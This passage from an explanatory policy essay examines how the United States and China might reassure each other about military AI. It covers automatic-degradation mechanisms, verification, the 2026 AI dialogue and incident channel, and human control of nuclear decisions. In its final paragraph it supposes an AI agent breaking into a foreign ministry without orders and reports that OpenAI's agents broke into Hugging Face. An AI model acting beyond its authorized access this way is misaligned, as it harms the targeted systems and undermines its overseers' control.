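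The third is automatic degradation, in which a first strike by the United States would trigger damage to its own assets, such as a power cut at its military data centres. It resembles the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which would restore United Nations sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A rival might set off the mechanism with false evidence of an attack, so the United States would want to be very sure the trigger was reliable before agreeing to the arrangement.

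None of the three would work if the United States could secretly build other weapons or AI systems without the restrictions. Its rivals would have to confirm that the systems they knew about were safe and that there were no others. To rule out a secret data centre, they might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country, which would also give them a map of targets.

Partial reassurance may still be enough, because a real rival would be uncertain about more than American intentions. Suppose China saw a 50% chance that AI could bring dominance at all, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it, and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it against China. The combined risk would be 15%, below the 20% limit in the example above. If the first two chances each rose to 90%, the combined risk would be about 49%, and American promises would have to bring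 the third below about 25% to prevent an attack. Restraint is therefore easiest to show early, while nobody is sure that dominance is possible. Patell and Guest write mainly about the United States and leave open how China could offer similar assurances, or what the two countries might do together.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing have so far taken much smaller steps. Shortly before Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, American officials proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as wanting to move from "opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. A report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua described the two countries' talks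 on AI as candid, in-depth and constructive (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, China Daily, 2026).

The two governments then described the summit differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". But the passages of the Chinese statement that Lonergan quotes use only the word "AI" and do not mention an incident channel. In them, Beijing said that the two countries could continue their dialogue, discuss AI's risks and benefits and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI "must be kept under human control".

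The words a government uses to describe AI could matter. Mueller advises a country that is ahead in AI not to oversell the technology's military potential to a nervous rival. An American government that calls the whole field "superintelligence" comes close to overselling it.

On 10 November Bessent said Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where Asian and Pacific leaders were due to meet on 18 and 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings but warned against illusions about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve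 the American lead. As of 10 November the Shenzhen talks had not yet taken place, and officials expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The most specific commitment is still Biden and Xi's agreement of November 2024 to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. It is a joint political statement, not a treaty, and it does not bind Russia or any other nuclear power. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. The Chinese statement of September 2026 covers AI in general, but is vaguer about what a human has to control.

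Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the 2024 promise. They would find it much harder to promise to keep AI out of the reports and warnings that reach a president, since both armed forces want AI to help prepare them. The false report about the Chinese ship suggests that a human can be fully in control and still be badly misinformed.

Lonergan points out that the September agreement would not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and that it includes no means of verification or enforcement. She therefore compares it to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to improve transparency and communication between rivals. Such measures avoid much of the trade-off between reassurance and secrecy because they reveal little. They could help prevent an accidental war, but would do little to discourage a deliberate preventive attack.

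Perry World House is somewhat more hopeful about arms control where AI and nuclear weapons overlap. Traditional arms control is in poor shape, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. But concern about AI has created some momentum for new agreements. Perry World House thinks such a fast-moving technology is easier to regulate than people claim, because armed forces take years to adopt it. It also sees an advantage in the involvement of private companies. Many of their standards and testing practices are already public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

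Sharing test methods, as Bessent proposed, fits this approach well. It would reveal far less than showing a rival the models, although a test for a dangerous ability also lets the rival measure its own progress towards that ability.

The incident channel would be useful if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry without orders, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Washington could use it to warn Beijing before Beijing mistook the intrusion for an attack. A government that had ordered the intrusion could also claim it was unauthorized, but Beijing would have more reason to believe a warning that arrived before it had noticed the intrusion and explained how to shut the agent out. A real attacker would lose its access by sending such a warning.
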